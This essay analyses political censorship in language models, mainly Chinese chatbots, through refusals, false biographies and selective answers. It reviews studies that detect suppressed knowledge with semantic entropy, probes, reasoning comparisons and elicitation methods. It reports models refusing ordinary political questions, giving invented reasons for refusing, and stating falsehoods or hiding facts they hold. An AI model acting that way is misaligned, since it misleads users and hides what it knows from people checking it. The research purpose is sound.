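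The models often gave untrue reasons for refusing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to write a flyer against Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, on the ground that it didn't write flyers against any political figure in any country, but it wrote all five against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro's refusals to write flyers about Xi similarly cited a general rule against attacking world leaders, but it wrote every flyer the Board requested about the leaders of Chile, Japan and Taiwan. As far as the Board could tell, no such rules existed. A user who received one of these refusals would have seen what looked like an openly stated policy, and would have had to ask about other leaders to find out that it didn't apply to them.

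## Why a false answer can hide suppression better than a missing one

A user who gets a refusal knows that something is missing, even if the stated reason is untrue. A user who gets a false biography doesn't. Pan and Xu suspect that people will therefore find censorship harder to recognise in a language model than in a blocked website. Their idea depends on four premises:

1. People look for the cause of a gap only if they notice the gap.
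2. A false answer fills the gap, so they don't notice it.
3. Language models often give false answers that nobody intended.
4. One false answer is therefore only weak evidence of suppression, even to somebody who knows it is false.

The argument combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that people won't look for suppression behind a false answer. The second is that even if they did, they couldn't conclude much from the answer.

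### Four models and one wrong biography

Suppose that four language models all reply, in the same words, that Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese scientist.

The uninformed model's training text contained almost nothing about Liu, so it generated a plausible description. The edited model had learned who he was, but its developer changed its weights to remove the information. The coached model still has the information, but its developer trained it to give a different answer. Something like this may happen in practice, since *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge* describes several Chinese models as trained to censor political subjects. The filtered model writes a correct biography, but separate software replaces it with the false one before anything reaches the screen.

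Only the uninformed model made an innocent error, and even that error may have arisen because censors removed pages about Liu from the web. The user sees the same sentence from each model, so knowing that it is false doesn't help the user tell which model wrote it.

The filters in the five Chinese services that Ablove and colleagues tested were cruder than the imaginary one. They replaced blocked answers with a warning, a refusal or a fragment of text, not an invented fact. Doubao came closest to hiding the replacement. It could write most of an answer, stop, and end with an apology that looked like part of the reply, but a pop-up message also suggested changing the subject.

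Suppose four search engines all fail to show the Nobel Committee's announcement. One engine's crawler never found the page, another's operator deleted it from the index, a third ranks it two hundredth, and the fourth blocks the query and returns only approved sites. Someone who reads the first page of results can't tell these causes apart. Search engines, like language models, can therefore fail in the same way for different reasons. If a false answer hides suppression better than a missing one, the two tools must differ in how often they fail without suppression or in how likely people are to notice those failures.

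### How much one wrong answer proves

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. Here it is the number of times more probable a wrong answer is if suppression is at work than if it isn't. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability, multiplies the odds by this ratio:

$$\text{odds of suppression after the answer} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{wrong answer} \mid \text{suppression})}{P(\text{wrong answer} \mid \text{no suppression})}$$

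Pan and Xu found that about 22% of DeepSeek's replies were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models. Suppose these are the rates of wrong answers with and without suppression. A wrong answer is then between 2.2 (22/10) and about 3.7 (22/6) times as likely with suppression as without it. For someone who initially gave suppression a 1% probability, or odds of 1 to 99, one wrong answer would raise the odds to between 2.2 and 3.7 to 99, a probability of only about 2% to 4%.

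Now suppose that a search engine's index contains no page about a famous person. Assume this would happen 90% of the time if somebody were suppressing information about that person, and 0.1% of the time otherwise. The likelihood ratio is 900, so the same 1% suspicion rises to about 90%.

The search figures are assumptions, and the model figures come from a study that wasn't designed to measure this. Pan and Xu did not establish that suppression caused DeepSeek's errors, and some of the 22% presumably had other causes.

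The contrast also depends heavily on the choice of examples. One missing page is much weaker evidence than a person missing from the results altogether. If a particular page about Liu had a 90% chance of being absent under suppression and a 30% chance otherwise, the ratio would be 3 and the suspicion would rise to 3%, no more than after a wrong answer. Even 30% may be too low, because ordinary turnover replaces most of the pages Google shows for a query within a few months. By contrast, a model that called Albert Einstein a footballer would arouse strong suspicion. If models made that mistake 22% of the time under suppression and 0.1% of the time otherwise, the ratio would be 220 and the suspicion would reach 69%.

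Suppression is easier to hide when the resulting failure would be unsurprising as an accident. For moderately well-known people, this means a language model can hide it better than a search engine. A dozen web pages about a local activist are enough for a search engine to find one of them, so an empty result would be odd. But they may be too few for a model to learn the facts reliably, so a wrong biography would not be surprising.

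The user's initial suspicion also affects the result. Someone who asks a Chinese chatbot about Tiananmen Square, knowing that regulators check its answers, might reasonably put the chance of suppression at 50% beforehand, and one wrong answer would raise that to between 69% and 79%. But users don't always know whose model they are using. Pan and Xu warn that companies outside China may unintentionally pass on censorship when they build products on Chinese models, and mention concerns about GeoGPT, a chatbot for geologists based on Alibaba's Qwen.

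### How many questions it takes

Evidence from several questions can be combined. If the model answers wrongly 22% of the time with suppression and 8% without, each wrong answer multiplies the odds of suppression by 2.75, and each right answer multiplies them by 78/92, or about 0.85. Seven wrong answers in a row would raise the probability of suppression from 1% to above 90% if the errors were independent. They often won't be, because a model that has one fact about Liu wrong is likely to have others wrong for the same reason.

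Such a run would also be rare, since even the suspect model gets most questions right. A more realistic test compares the error rates of two models over many questions. The usual formula for the number of questions each model needs is

$$n \approx \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates and *p̄* is their average. The number 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 22% and 8%, each model needs about 100 questions. If the innocent rate is 6%, about 73 are enough, and if it is 10%, each model needs about 146.

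Pan and Xu's 145 questions were about the right number for comparing models, but few users will ask a chatbot a hundred factual questions about Chinese politics and check the answers. Asking one question a hundred times wouldn't show how the model treats a subject, because it measures only how stable one answer is. And a difference in error rates, however well established, doesn't show why one model is wrong more often.

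### When silence is evidence

People don't need to check whether the Eiffel Tower is still standing, because they would have heard if it had collapsed. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg wrote about this kind of inference in *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011), and later explained its risks in a newspaper article.

Goldberg's *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage* begins with a friend who refused to believe that extreme poverty had fallen sharply around the world. He reasoned that he would have heard about it, but the news sources he followed had barely covered it. Goldberg calls this reasoning the "no news shortcut". It assumes that the facts are easy to observe, that competent reporters would succeed in publishing them, and that the person would come across the reports. The shortcut is fairly safe for news about the Eiffel Tower but risky for news about conditions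 in the local prison.

Suppression makes the assumption about publishing false, and the person using the shortcut may have no way of knowing. Levy (2026) makes this point about a related inference in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*. He argues that ordinary people can dismiss a poor objection to established science without seeing anyone answer it, because a good objection would have changed experts' minds and the change would have made the news. The inference is sound only if experts and news media are reliable. Someone who relies on unreliable ones may have the same thoughts and feel just as justified.

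Levy also limits the inference to matters that would attract attention. A new date for the Bronze Age eruption of Santorini might never reach the newspapers, so not having heard of one proves nothing. He thinks that at first sight the inference still holds under some censorship, but he leaves open how much.

A false biography can mislead readers through the no news shortcut. A reader who learns from a chatbot that Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese scientist will assume that he didn't win the Nobel Peace Prize, since any decent biography would mention it. This gives the reader a reason to disbelieve the next person who mentions the prize, much as Goldberg's friend disbelieved him. An empty results page might also lead someone to think that no such person existed, but it doesn't give them a competing account to defend.

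### Why an unreliable source gives cover

People who know that a government censors the news can treat silence as a bad sign. Shadmehr and Bernhardt (2015), in *State Censorship*, build a mathematical model of this. A ruler wants to avoid a revolution. The media sometimes discover how good or bad the present government is, and the ruler can pay a cost to stop them from reporting it. A citizen then decides whether to revolt, and does so if

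$$\varepsilon < R - E[\gamma \mid \Omega] - \mu_r$$

Here *R* is the benefit the citizen expects from a successful revolution, *γ* is the quality of the present government as the news would reveal it, and Ω is what the media reported, which may be nothing. The term *ε* represents the citizen's private reasons for staying loyal, and *μᵣ* reflects the punishment for a failed revolt.

When the media report nothing, the citizen has to estimate *γ* from the silence. The journalists may have found nothing, or the ruler may have hidden what they found. The citizen allows for both, and so thinks somewhat worse of the government. The ruler censors only news bad enough to make censorship worthwhile.

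A ruler would gain by committing in advance to censor slightly less, because citizens would then find silence less suspicious. Without that commitment, he censors more than is good for him, because each time bad news arrives he considers only the damage from that item and ignores that censoring often makes citizens more suspicious of silence.

The strength of the media also matters. Where journalists uncover most things, silence is suspicious, so the ruler censors only very bad news. Where they uncover little, silence is normal, and he can hide even moderately bad news. A simplified example with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. Suppose the government is bad with a probability of 20%, journalists discover its true quality with probability *q*, and the ruler suppresses every bad report but lets every good one through. Then

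$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8(1-q)}$$

Silence raises the probability of a bad government from 20% to 71% if journalists discover the truth 90% of the time, but only to 22% if they discover it 10% of the time.

If a language model takes the place of the journalists in Shadmehr and Bernhardt's model, their result supports the claim that a tool's many innocent failures make deliberate ones harder to detect. But it doesn't show that a false answer hides suppression better than a missing one, because their ruler can hide news but can't replace it with something untrue. A search engine that often missed important pages would give a censor the same protection, since the protection comes from the tool's unreliability.

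### What people do when they notice censorship

The evidence that it matters whether people notice suppression comes from older media. The political scientist Margaret Roberts studied how China controls the internet, and argues in *Censored* (2018) that censorship can work very well even when it is easy to get round. She told Farrell, in *China is weaponizing online distraction*, that most people online are impatient, so making some information slightly harder to find, and some slightly easier, has a large effect on what they read. Censors can do this without users realising. Obvious censorship is riskier for the government, because people learn from it that there is something to hide.

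Roberts gave Farrell an example from a paper she wrote with Will Hobbs. China suddenly blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, and many people who had never evaded the country's internet controls began to do so. VPN Express, an app for getting round the controls, rose from 1,229th to sixth in iPhone downloads in China within a day. About half of Instagram's Chinese users kept using Instagram. People who got round the controls could also reach pages the government had blocked for years. Views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages, which included the one on Liu Xiaobo, rose sharply.

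Most of these people wanted their photographs back and had shown little interest in politics. They reacted because an app they used every day had stopped working. A chatbot that gives a false biography hasn't stopped working, so it gives people no similar reason to react. But the other half of Instagram's users gave up, so even an obvious block worked on many people.

*The Impact of Media Censorship*, published in the American Economic Review, reports a field experiment in China that gave people an uncensored internet connection and followed them for 18 months. Free access alone did not lead them to seek out politically sensitive information, but temporary encouragement did, and the effect lasted after the encouragement ended. People plausibly investigate only the gaps they notice, but this result suggests that they often don't investigate even when they easily could.

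Pan and Xu expect false answers to harm most the users who know least. Politically informed users may ask a chatbot about a dissident mainly to test it, and they learn little from the answer. Someone who has never heard of the dissident is asking for the facts and has no basis for rejecting a false answer. This expectation is reasonable, but none of these studies observed people reading a chatbot's false answers, so they don't show how often users notice or what they do next.

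### Search results also fill the gap

Search engines rarely leave a visible gap where a result is missing, contrary to the argument's premise. When an engine demotes a page, another moves up, and the user still sees ten results. Roberts counts rearranging search results among the methods that redirect people without making the censorship obvious. Soft keyword blocking goes further and fills the whole page with approved sources.

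An accurate comparison is between a false answer and a full page of search results that lacks the important one. A reader who knows nothing about the subject would suspect neither. The search engine's advantage is that a reader who does become suspicious can look for a known page or try another engine.

An empty results page is more conspicuous than a false answer, and the calculation with a likelihood ratio of 900 applies to it. But a censor who wants to avoid attention will not choose an empty page.

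### Refusals are common and conspicuous

Suppression in language models is often not disguised as error. When Reporters Without Borders asked three of China's main chatbots about the life of Liu Xiaobo, none gave any information about him. Few readers would take the reply the organisation quotes for a hallucination, because the chatbot says it can't answer for the time being and suggests changing the subject.

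In Pan and Xu's experiment, all four Chinese models refused more often than they gave completely inaccurate answers, though for ChatGLM the difference was small. The paper's supporting information has enough data to calculate a likelihood ratio for each kind of reply. For the rate without suppression, the ratios for refusals use 2.8%, the highest refusal rate of any American model, and those for wrong answers use the GPT models' range of 6% to 10%.

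| Model, asked in Chinese | Refused | Likelihood ratio of a refusal | Completely inaccurate | Likelihood ratio of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% | 21 | 8.3% | 0.8 to 1.4 |
| DeepSeek | 36% | 13 | 22% | 2.2 to 3.7 |
| Ernie Bot | 32% | 11 | 17.7% | 1.8 to 3.0 |
| ChatGLM | 10% | 3.6 | 8.6% | 0.9 to 1.4 |

The table is based on the same assumption as the earlier calculation, that suppression explains the difference between the Chinese and American models. On that assumption, a refusal from DeepSeek raises a 1% suspicion of suppression to about 11%, an increase several times as large as a wrong answer produces. The contrast is clearest for BaiChuan, which refused most often but gave wrong answers about as often as the GPT models, so its wrong answers are no evidence of suppression.

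Refusals reveal that a model is suppressing information, but they may also draw attention away from its false answers. Someone who has seen DeepSeek decline several political questions could conclude that it declines whenever a subject is forbidden, and so trust it when it replies. That trust would be misplaced, because about one in five of DeepSeek's replies in Pan and Xu's test was completely inaccurate. An experiment could test whether users actually reason this way.

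### One document can refute a false biography

A false answer is easier to disprove than a missing one, because a single reliable document can show that it is wrong. The Nobel Committee's announcement, for example, is enough to show that Liu Xiaobo was not a Japanese scientist. A search engine that merely ranks the announcement too low makes no false statement that a document could disprove.

Pan and Xu's list of questions shows that the reply about the Japanese scientist came from asking about "the Nobel Peace Prize winner Liu Xiaobo". Anyone who typed those words would have known at once that something was wrong with the reply. Many of the other questions also include part of the answer, such as "the reporter Gao Yu" and "the lawyer Pu Zhiqiang". A user who typed only a name would not have had such a clue, so the experiment is weak evidence of how convincing the false replies would be to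 the people most likely to believe them.

East Germany provides evidence of what happens when people can compare their news with another source. In *Sometimes Less Is More*, Gläßel and Paula (2019) studied state television news there in 1989. They combined 17,551 approval ratings from weekly surveys with daily records of what West German news programmes had broadcast. Only some parts of the country could receive West German television, and the news changed from week to week, so the researchers could compare ratings across both places and times. Viewers who could see the Western reports strongly disapproved of the blatant censorship on their own news.

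Reception depended largely on where people lived, so the result is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of people who chose different channels would be. It suggests that censorship can turn viewers against state news once they find out about it. But East Germans could easily compare state news with another version, which was on television in their own language every evening. A chatbot user has to decide to look for a second source, and most people who see an AI summary don't even open the links it offers.

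Refuting a false answer also doesn't reveal why the model gave it. The Committee's announcement proves that all four models in the thought experiment are wrong, but it doesn't show which of their developers had something to hide.

An answer that is true but incomplete cannot be refuted. When a Chinese model described how the government manages the internet lawfully and left out the Great Firewall, no document could have shown any of its sentences to be false. Such an answer may hide suppression better than a fabrication or an empty page. A search engine can produce much the same effect by showing only official sources.

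### Better models give less cover

A deliberate falsehood can be mistaken for an innocent error only while innocent errors are common. If the innocent error rate fell to 2% and the rate under suppression stayed at 22%, the likelihood ratio would rise to 11, and one wrong answer would raise the estimated probability of suppression from 1% to 10%. Comparing two models would take about 40 questions per model instead of 100.

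This is slightly too optimistic, because a suppressed model would also make fewer innocent errors as it improved. If 8 of DeepSeek's 22 percentage points were innocent and these fell to 2, its total would drop to 16%, and the ratio would still rise, to 8. In Shadmehr and Bernhardt's terms, a more reliable model resembles a stronger press, which makes each failure more suspicious and gives a censor a reason to interfere less often. But the leading models still differ greatly in how often they answer hard questions wrongly, so users can't assume that innocent errors have become rare in the model they use.

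Suppression is also concentrated in particular subjects. Pan and Xu found that BaiChuan refused most often when asked about democratic movements, such as the Tiananmen protests, followed by questions about ethnic minorities and about protests and associations. It rarely refused questions about China's leaders, government policies or historical events. The other Chinese models showed a similar pattern. These findings are for refusals, but deliberate false answers would presumably cluster around the same subjects.

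Clustering makes an error on a sensitive subject more telling than the average suggests. Suppose that a model's overall error rate is 22%, but that it errs on only 8% of ordinary questions and all the extra errors fall on the most sensitive fifth. Its error rate on those sensitive questions would be

$$\frac{0.22 - 0.8 \times 0.08}{0.2} = 0.78$$

or 78%. Against an innocent rate of 8%, the likelihood ratio for a wrong answer on a sensitive subject would be almost 10, whereas a wrong answer on any other subject would be no evidence of suppression.

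Innocent errors may also cluster on these subjects, because censors have removed material about them from the Chinese web. The problem is worse when the subject is obscure. One of Pan and Xu's questions concerns the death of Qian Yunhui, a village leader in Zhejiang. A model that gets him wrong may never have learned about him, and few of the people who ask will know enough to object. Ignorance is a less likely explanation when a capable model gets Liu Xiaobo wrong, because he is a Nobel laureate with a long record in many languages, and many readers could catch the mistake.

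## Tests that separate suppression from ordinary error

If a model calls Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist, a tester has to find out whether the model lacked the facts or withheld them. The four models in the thought experiment give the same false answer once, but they should differ under closer examination.

| Imaginary model | Answers when someone asks many times | What the weights contain |
|---|---|---|
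| Uninformed | probably a different guess each time | little or nothing about Liu |
| Edited | probably the same false answer | traces of the facts, or nothing if the edit was thorough |
| Coached | mostly the trained answer, perhaps sometimes the true one | the facts |
| Filtered | whatever the filter inserts | the facts |

A tester's access to the model determines how much they can observe. Anyone can type questions into a chat window. Some services also show the reasoning a model writes before it answers. If the developer has published the weights, testers can run the model without the provider's filters and record its internal activity.

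### Comparisons that need only a chat window

Pan and Xu compared answers across models, across languages, and between more and less sensitive questions. Each comparison tests a different explanation other than suppression. Other researchers have made the same three comparisons, and their results show how easily each can mislead.

Comparing models from the same country helps test whether their developers had access to the information. China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media, asked several Chinese chatbots about news that the authorities had restricted. DeepSeek and GLM-4.5 refused to discuss the trial of Huang Xueqin and Wang Jianbing in September 2023 for "subverting state power", while Ernie and Doubao answered in detail. Missing information is therefore a weak explanation for the refusals. Most of the chatbots showed no knowledge of a driver who hit a crowd outside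 a primary school in Zhejiang, but Kimi-K2 described the incident in detail, partly from WeChat articles that had since been deleted. The other chatbots may really have lacked the information, perhaps partly because of the deletions.

Comparing languages is harder, because models are inconsistent across languages even on harmless subjects. Von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026), in *PolyFact*, used 60,000 facts in 12 languages and describe how models trained mostly on English often hold a fact but fail to state it in another language. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) sampled repeated answers from four models and also found them unstable across languages. A tester therefore has to subtract the gap that appears on neutral questions. Suppose a model is wrong on 30% of sensitive questions in Chinese and 15% in English, and on 20% and 12% of neutral ones.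 The gap still to be explained is

$$(30 - 15) - (20 - 12) = 7 \text{ percentage points}$$

English isn't always the less censored language. Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, questioned 17 models about Taiwan's sovereignty and found that 15 took measurably different positions in Chinese and English. DeepSeek scored 5 out of 10 in Chinese but 1 out of 10 in English, and Qwen and Kimi also scored slightly lower in English. Several Western models scored lower in Chinese. Ko scored positions on a disputed political question, so the results are better evidence of slant than of missing facts, but testers still can't assume that a Chinese model's English answers are uncensored.

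Matching topics means asking the same kind of question about different countries, as the Oversight Board did with its flyers and poems. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu and colleagues, 2025) took prompts likely to trigger censorship in China and rewrote them for six countries. The seven models tested refused most often when the subject was China or Russia and least often when it was the United States or France. But a model that refused often for one country tended to refuse often for all of them, and the paper concluded that country context had no effect on refusals.

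Researchers also tried to separate political refusals from safety refusals by replacing the provocative requests with a milder question, which asked whether the model could answer questions about the same subjects. Refusing such a mild question is hard to justify on safety grounds. GPT-4o's refusal rate fell from 37% to 7%, while that of a smaller model based on DeepSeek-R1 fell from 26% to 12%, which suggests that the subject itself prompted a larger share of the DeepSeek model's refusals.

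The rate for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B fell from 63% to 27%, and the researchers named both it and DeepSeek as models that censor. That conclusion is doubtful, because 87% of Llama's replies to the mild questions were irrelevant or nonsensical, and the researchers left these out of the calculation. Only 3.5% of all Llama's replies were refusals. The study also doesn't cover false or selective answers.

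### Asking the same question many times

A model that is guessing should give varied answers, and a tester can measure the variation. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, proposed the best-known method. They ask a question several times, usually ten, and group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread across the groups:

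$$\text{semantic entropy} = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Here *pₖ* is the share of answers in group *k*. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

| How ten answers divide by meaning | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| all the same | −1 × ln 1 | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) | 0.33 nats |
| 4, 3, 2 and 1 | −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) | 1.28 nats |
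| all different | −10 × 0.1 ln 0.1 | 2.30 nats |

DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai. Their semantic entropy is ln 3, or 1.10 nats, the highest possible value for three answers.

This version of the method needs only the answers, so it works through a chat window. (Another version also uses the probabilities that the model assigns to its words.) Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and tasks. When a wrong answer and a right answer were picked at random, the wrong one had the higher semantic entropy about 79% of the time, compared with 69% for a measure based only on wording. The grouping sometimes fails. In one example, it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers and so flagged a correct reply.

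Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to find arbitrary errors. They say it doesn't cover falsehoods a model has learned from its training text, or cases in which a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward. If a developer trains a model to call Liu Xiaobo a scientist, the model may do so ten times out of ten and score 0, as would a model that always gives the right answer. High entropy is a sign of guessing, but low entropy doesn't show that an answer is true or that somebody planned it.

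Innocent errors can be stable too. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected errors that models repeated in all of 15 further attempts. Semantic entropy detected these errors about as well as a coin toss or worse, scoring 36% to 54% on the same scale as Farquhar and colleagues' 79%. It scored 82% to 92% on errors that varied. This difference is partly a result of the test's design, because the researchers sorted the errors by how consistent they were. More surprisingly, larger models made far fewer variable errors but about as many consistent ones. As models improve, a larger share of their innocent errors may therefore look like trained falsehoods.

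Models seldom share consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. A second model is therefore useful for detecting a wrong answer but less useful for explaining it, since innocent errors also tend to be stable and limited to one model. If several Chinese models gave the same false answer and foreign models didn't, coincidence would be a poor explanation, though state media in their shared training text could still be the cause.

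*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) combines semantic entropy with the model's uncertainty about individual words, but reports that consistently confident hallucinations remain hard to identify. It also notes that a small sample can miss a plausible answer. If a model gives the true answer one time in ten, the chance that ten attempts all miss it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Such a miss matters in testing for suppression, because an occasional true answer among many false ones is a sign that the model has the information.

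### Visible reasoning and avoided subjects

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a tester can compare the two. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked DeepSeek-R1 to comment on 646 subjects from articles that Chinese censors had suppressed, and on 20 unrelated subjects such as the death of Queen Elizabeth II. For 12 of the 646, the service returned an error or an empty reply. For another 72, or 11%, the reasoning mentioned key terms from the question but the answer contained none of them. This didn't happen for any of the unrelated subjects.

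Twenty controls are too few to be sure of the difference. If the true rate were also 11% for ordinary subjects, the chance of seeing no case among 20 would be about 9%. A term from the question that appears in the reasoning doesn't prove knowledge either, because the model may only be repeating the question. To see what the reasoning would normally lead to, the researchers gave it to another DeepSeek model and compared that model's answer with the original. The original answers more often lacked words about transparency, government accountability and public mobilisation. This is better evidence that the model dropped content between reasoning and answer, but the comparison could understate the loss, because the second model comes from the same developer and may avoid the same content.

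These methods require the tester to choose the subjects. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that searches for subjects a model avoids. The program gets the model to name sensitive subjects, checks whether the model refuses requests about each one, and uses the confirmed subjects to find more. This takes more control over the model's input than an ordinary chat window gives, but doesn't always require access to the model's weights.

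The researchers first tried the program on Tulu 3, whose developers have published the material they used to teach it to refuse. The program found 31 of the 36 subjects within 1,000 prompts according to the paper's summary, or 30 according to its detailed results. Asking the model for a list found 28, so the program added little. It helped more with a version of DeepSeek-R1, where it found subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party that direct questions had missed.

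The company Perplexity modified DeepSeek-R1 to remove its censorship, then tested the new model on a fixed set of questions and found no remaining censorship. Rager and colleagues agreed that the full model was robust, but in a compressed version, which stores its weights less precisely to save memory, their program found refusals that matched the Chinese Communist Party's positions. A test result for one version of a model may therefore not hold for another version that people use.

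They also examined a possible warning sign in DeepSeek-R1, reasoning that ends as soon as it begins. This occurred in 96% of refusals, but 40% of the replies with empty reasoning were not refusals, and these included short answers to harmless questions. Empty reasoning is therefore a reason to investigate further, not proof of suppression. The search program looks for refusals, so it could miss a subject on which the model always gives a fluent but false answer.

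### Facts that a model holds but does not state

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) provides the most direct evidence about false answers. The researchers started with 960 questions on 12 subjects censored in China, including Liu Xiaobo. They kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately and used 90 of these for the main tests. GPT-4.1 mini, which lacks this censorship, answered each question 20 times. From its answers, the researchers compiled more than 1,500 reference facts, keeping only those that recurred and that another model judged correct.

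They then put each question ten times to two open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| | Responses that contradict a reference fact | Refusals | Reference facts in an average response | Reference facts recovered from ten responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 36.6% | 6.4% | 44.9% | 68.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 45.4% | 17.6% | 14.1% | 26.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 3.9% | 0% | 82.0% | 97.8% |

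(A fact counts as recovered if the ten responses state it correctly more often than they contradict it.)

These rates are high partly because the researchers selected questions that produced falsehoods, so they don't describe Chinese politics in general. GPT-4.1 mini also has an advantage because it supplied the facts. More importantly, the Qwen models sometimes correctly answered questions they had answered falsely on other attempts. One question was what led to Liu Xiaobo's detention in 2008, and the reference facts include his work on Charter 08. An accurate account of a charter and a criminal charge is much less likely to be a lucky guess than a correct birthday is.

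Several methods drew out more of the truth. One raised the share of facts recovered from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking from 26% to 73% without giving the model any information about the censored subjects, so the facts must already have been in its weights. No method removed all the falsehoods. With the best method for Qwen3-32B, 16.9% of responses still contradicted the reference facts. Some of these contradictions are probably ordinary error, since even GPT-4.1 mini contradicted the reference facts in 3.9% of its responses. The best method for DeepSeek-R1 came close to that level, reducing the share from 37.6% to 5.6%.

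The researchers also tested ways of detecting a false answer after the model has given it. They showed the model its own answer as if another model had written it and asked whether it was accurate, or asked the model directly whether its last answer contained anything inaccurate or biased. They also used probes, which are small programs that classify a model's internal activity. They trained the probes on activity recorded while the model processed the same statements under two instructions, one to be accurate and one to be inaccurate, so that the probes couldn't rely on the statements' wording.

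| Method | Qwen3-32B: false answers flagged | True answers wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy | Qwen3-VL-8B: false answers flagged | True answers wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini as judge | 89.8% | 6.1% | 91.8% | 99.1% | 6.5% | 96.3% |
| Same model, answer shown as another's | 80.9% | 8.3% | 86.3% | 95.5% | 29.0% | 83.2% |
| Same model, asked about its last answer | 77.6% | 27.0% | 75.3% | 20.5% | 51.6% | 34.4% |
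| Probe | 85.7% | 43.0% | 71.3% | 68.7% | 3.2% | 82.7% |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of false answers that a method flags and the share of true answers that it passes, so guessing would score 50%. The models were good at recognising their own falsehoods when those falsehoods seemed to come from elsewhere. Direct questions worked much less well, and worse than guessing for the smaller model. The researchers left out answers that were hard to label as true or false, which makes the task easier than it would be in practice.

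If a model can flag its own false answer, that suggests it has better information than it gave, but models can also flag ordinary wrong guesses. On questions about subjects such as trivia and biology, Farquhar and colleagues found that a model's own estimate of whether its answer was true ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 70% of the time. Casademunt and colleagues didn't compare the censored answers with ordinary errors about obscure subjects, so their detection figures measure how well each method finds falsehoods, not how well it separates deliberate falsehoods from accidental ones.

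Another test looks for knowledge in a model's internal activity instead of its answers. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) compares the activity for a question that names someone with the activity for the same question without the identifying details. The differences should point in similar directions across questions if the model has information about the subject, and scatter if it doesn't. In ten open-weight models, this test separated questions about Harry Potter from questions about invented authors every time.

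If a model outputs that it has no information about a famous dissident, researchers could use the pattern to judge whether that is plausible. But Peleg and colleagues haven't tested political censorship, and their comparison is an easy one because Harry Potter is extremely well known and the invented authors appear nowhere in the training text. Someone like the village leader Qian Yunhui would fall in between. The Harry Potter questions also all concern one fictional world, while the others concern different authors, and that alone might make the differences scatter more. Nobody can directly observe what a model has learned, so researchers have no perfect standard for checking such a measure.

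Proving that a model holds a fact doesn't show why it states something else. The model may fail to express the fact in a particular language, or its training text may contain both the true account and an official false one. Comparing its answers on sensitive subjects with its answers on less sensitive ones, as Pan and Xu did, helps to narrow down the cause.

### What the tests miss

Most of these tests require somebody who knows the truth. Some of Casademunt's colleagues had earlier tried investigating models without knowing it. One of them, who knew nothing about the spiritual movement Falun Gong, questioned a Qwen model and concluded that Falun Gong was a small organisation whose members China had prosecuted for ordinary crimes. The movement had tens of millions of followers at its peak, and international investigations have documented torture and mass arbitrary detention of its members.

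The same group built a harder test around an attack in Zhuhai in November 2024, when a man drove into a crowd and killed 35 people. China executed him the following January. The researchers had an AI agent with no record of the attack investigate Kimi K2, whose answers ranged from denying that the attack had happened to describing it with the wrong month and an invented slashing. The agent couldn't work out the attack, the driver's name and his execution from scratch, and it did poorly even after the researchers split the task in two. A human investigator also gave up on finding out the driver's fate and concluded that the model didn't know it. That conclusion was wrong, because another run with an AI agent eventually got the answer.

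An investigator who already knows the truth can rely on that knowledge instead of what the model reveals. When the agent investigated Falun Gong, a subject it already knew, its conclusions were mostly correct, but it relied heavily on its own knowledge in three of five runs. Testers therefore need to record exactly what the model wrote and check their conclusions against it.

No test can recover a fact that never entered the training text. If censors removed it from the web before the training text was collected, the model's internal activity will look like ordinary ignorance. Only an outside source, such as an archived page or a witness, can show that something is missing. The same could be true of a fact that was thoroughly deleted from the model's weights.

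Closed models allow still fewer tests, because outsiders can study only their replies. *Seamless Deception* (Ashok, Armstrong and May, 2026) tested whether replies on unrelated subjects could reveal that a model was hiding knowledge. The researchers made models hide what they knew about a subject such as athletes or wars, had them write short stories, and trained a program to distinguish these stories from those of honest models. The program was right more than 95% of the time when the researchers had changed the weights to hide the knowledge. When they had instead given the model a hidden instruction, the program usually failed on unfamiliar models and subjects, and it did no better than chance on any model with more than 70 billion weights, including GPT-4 and GPT-5.

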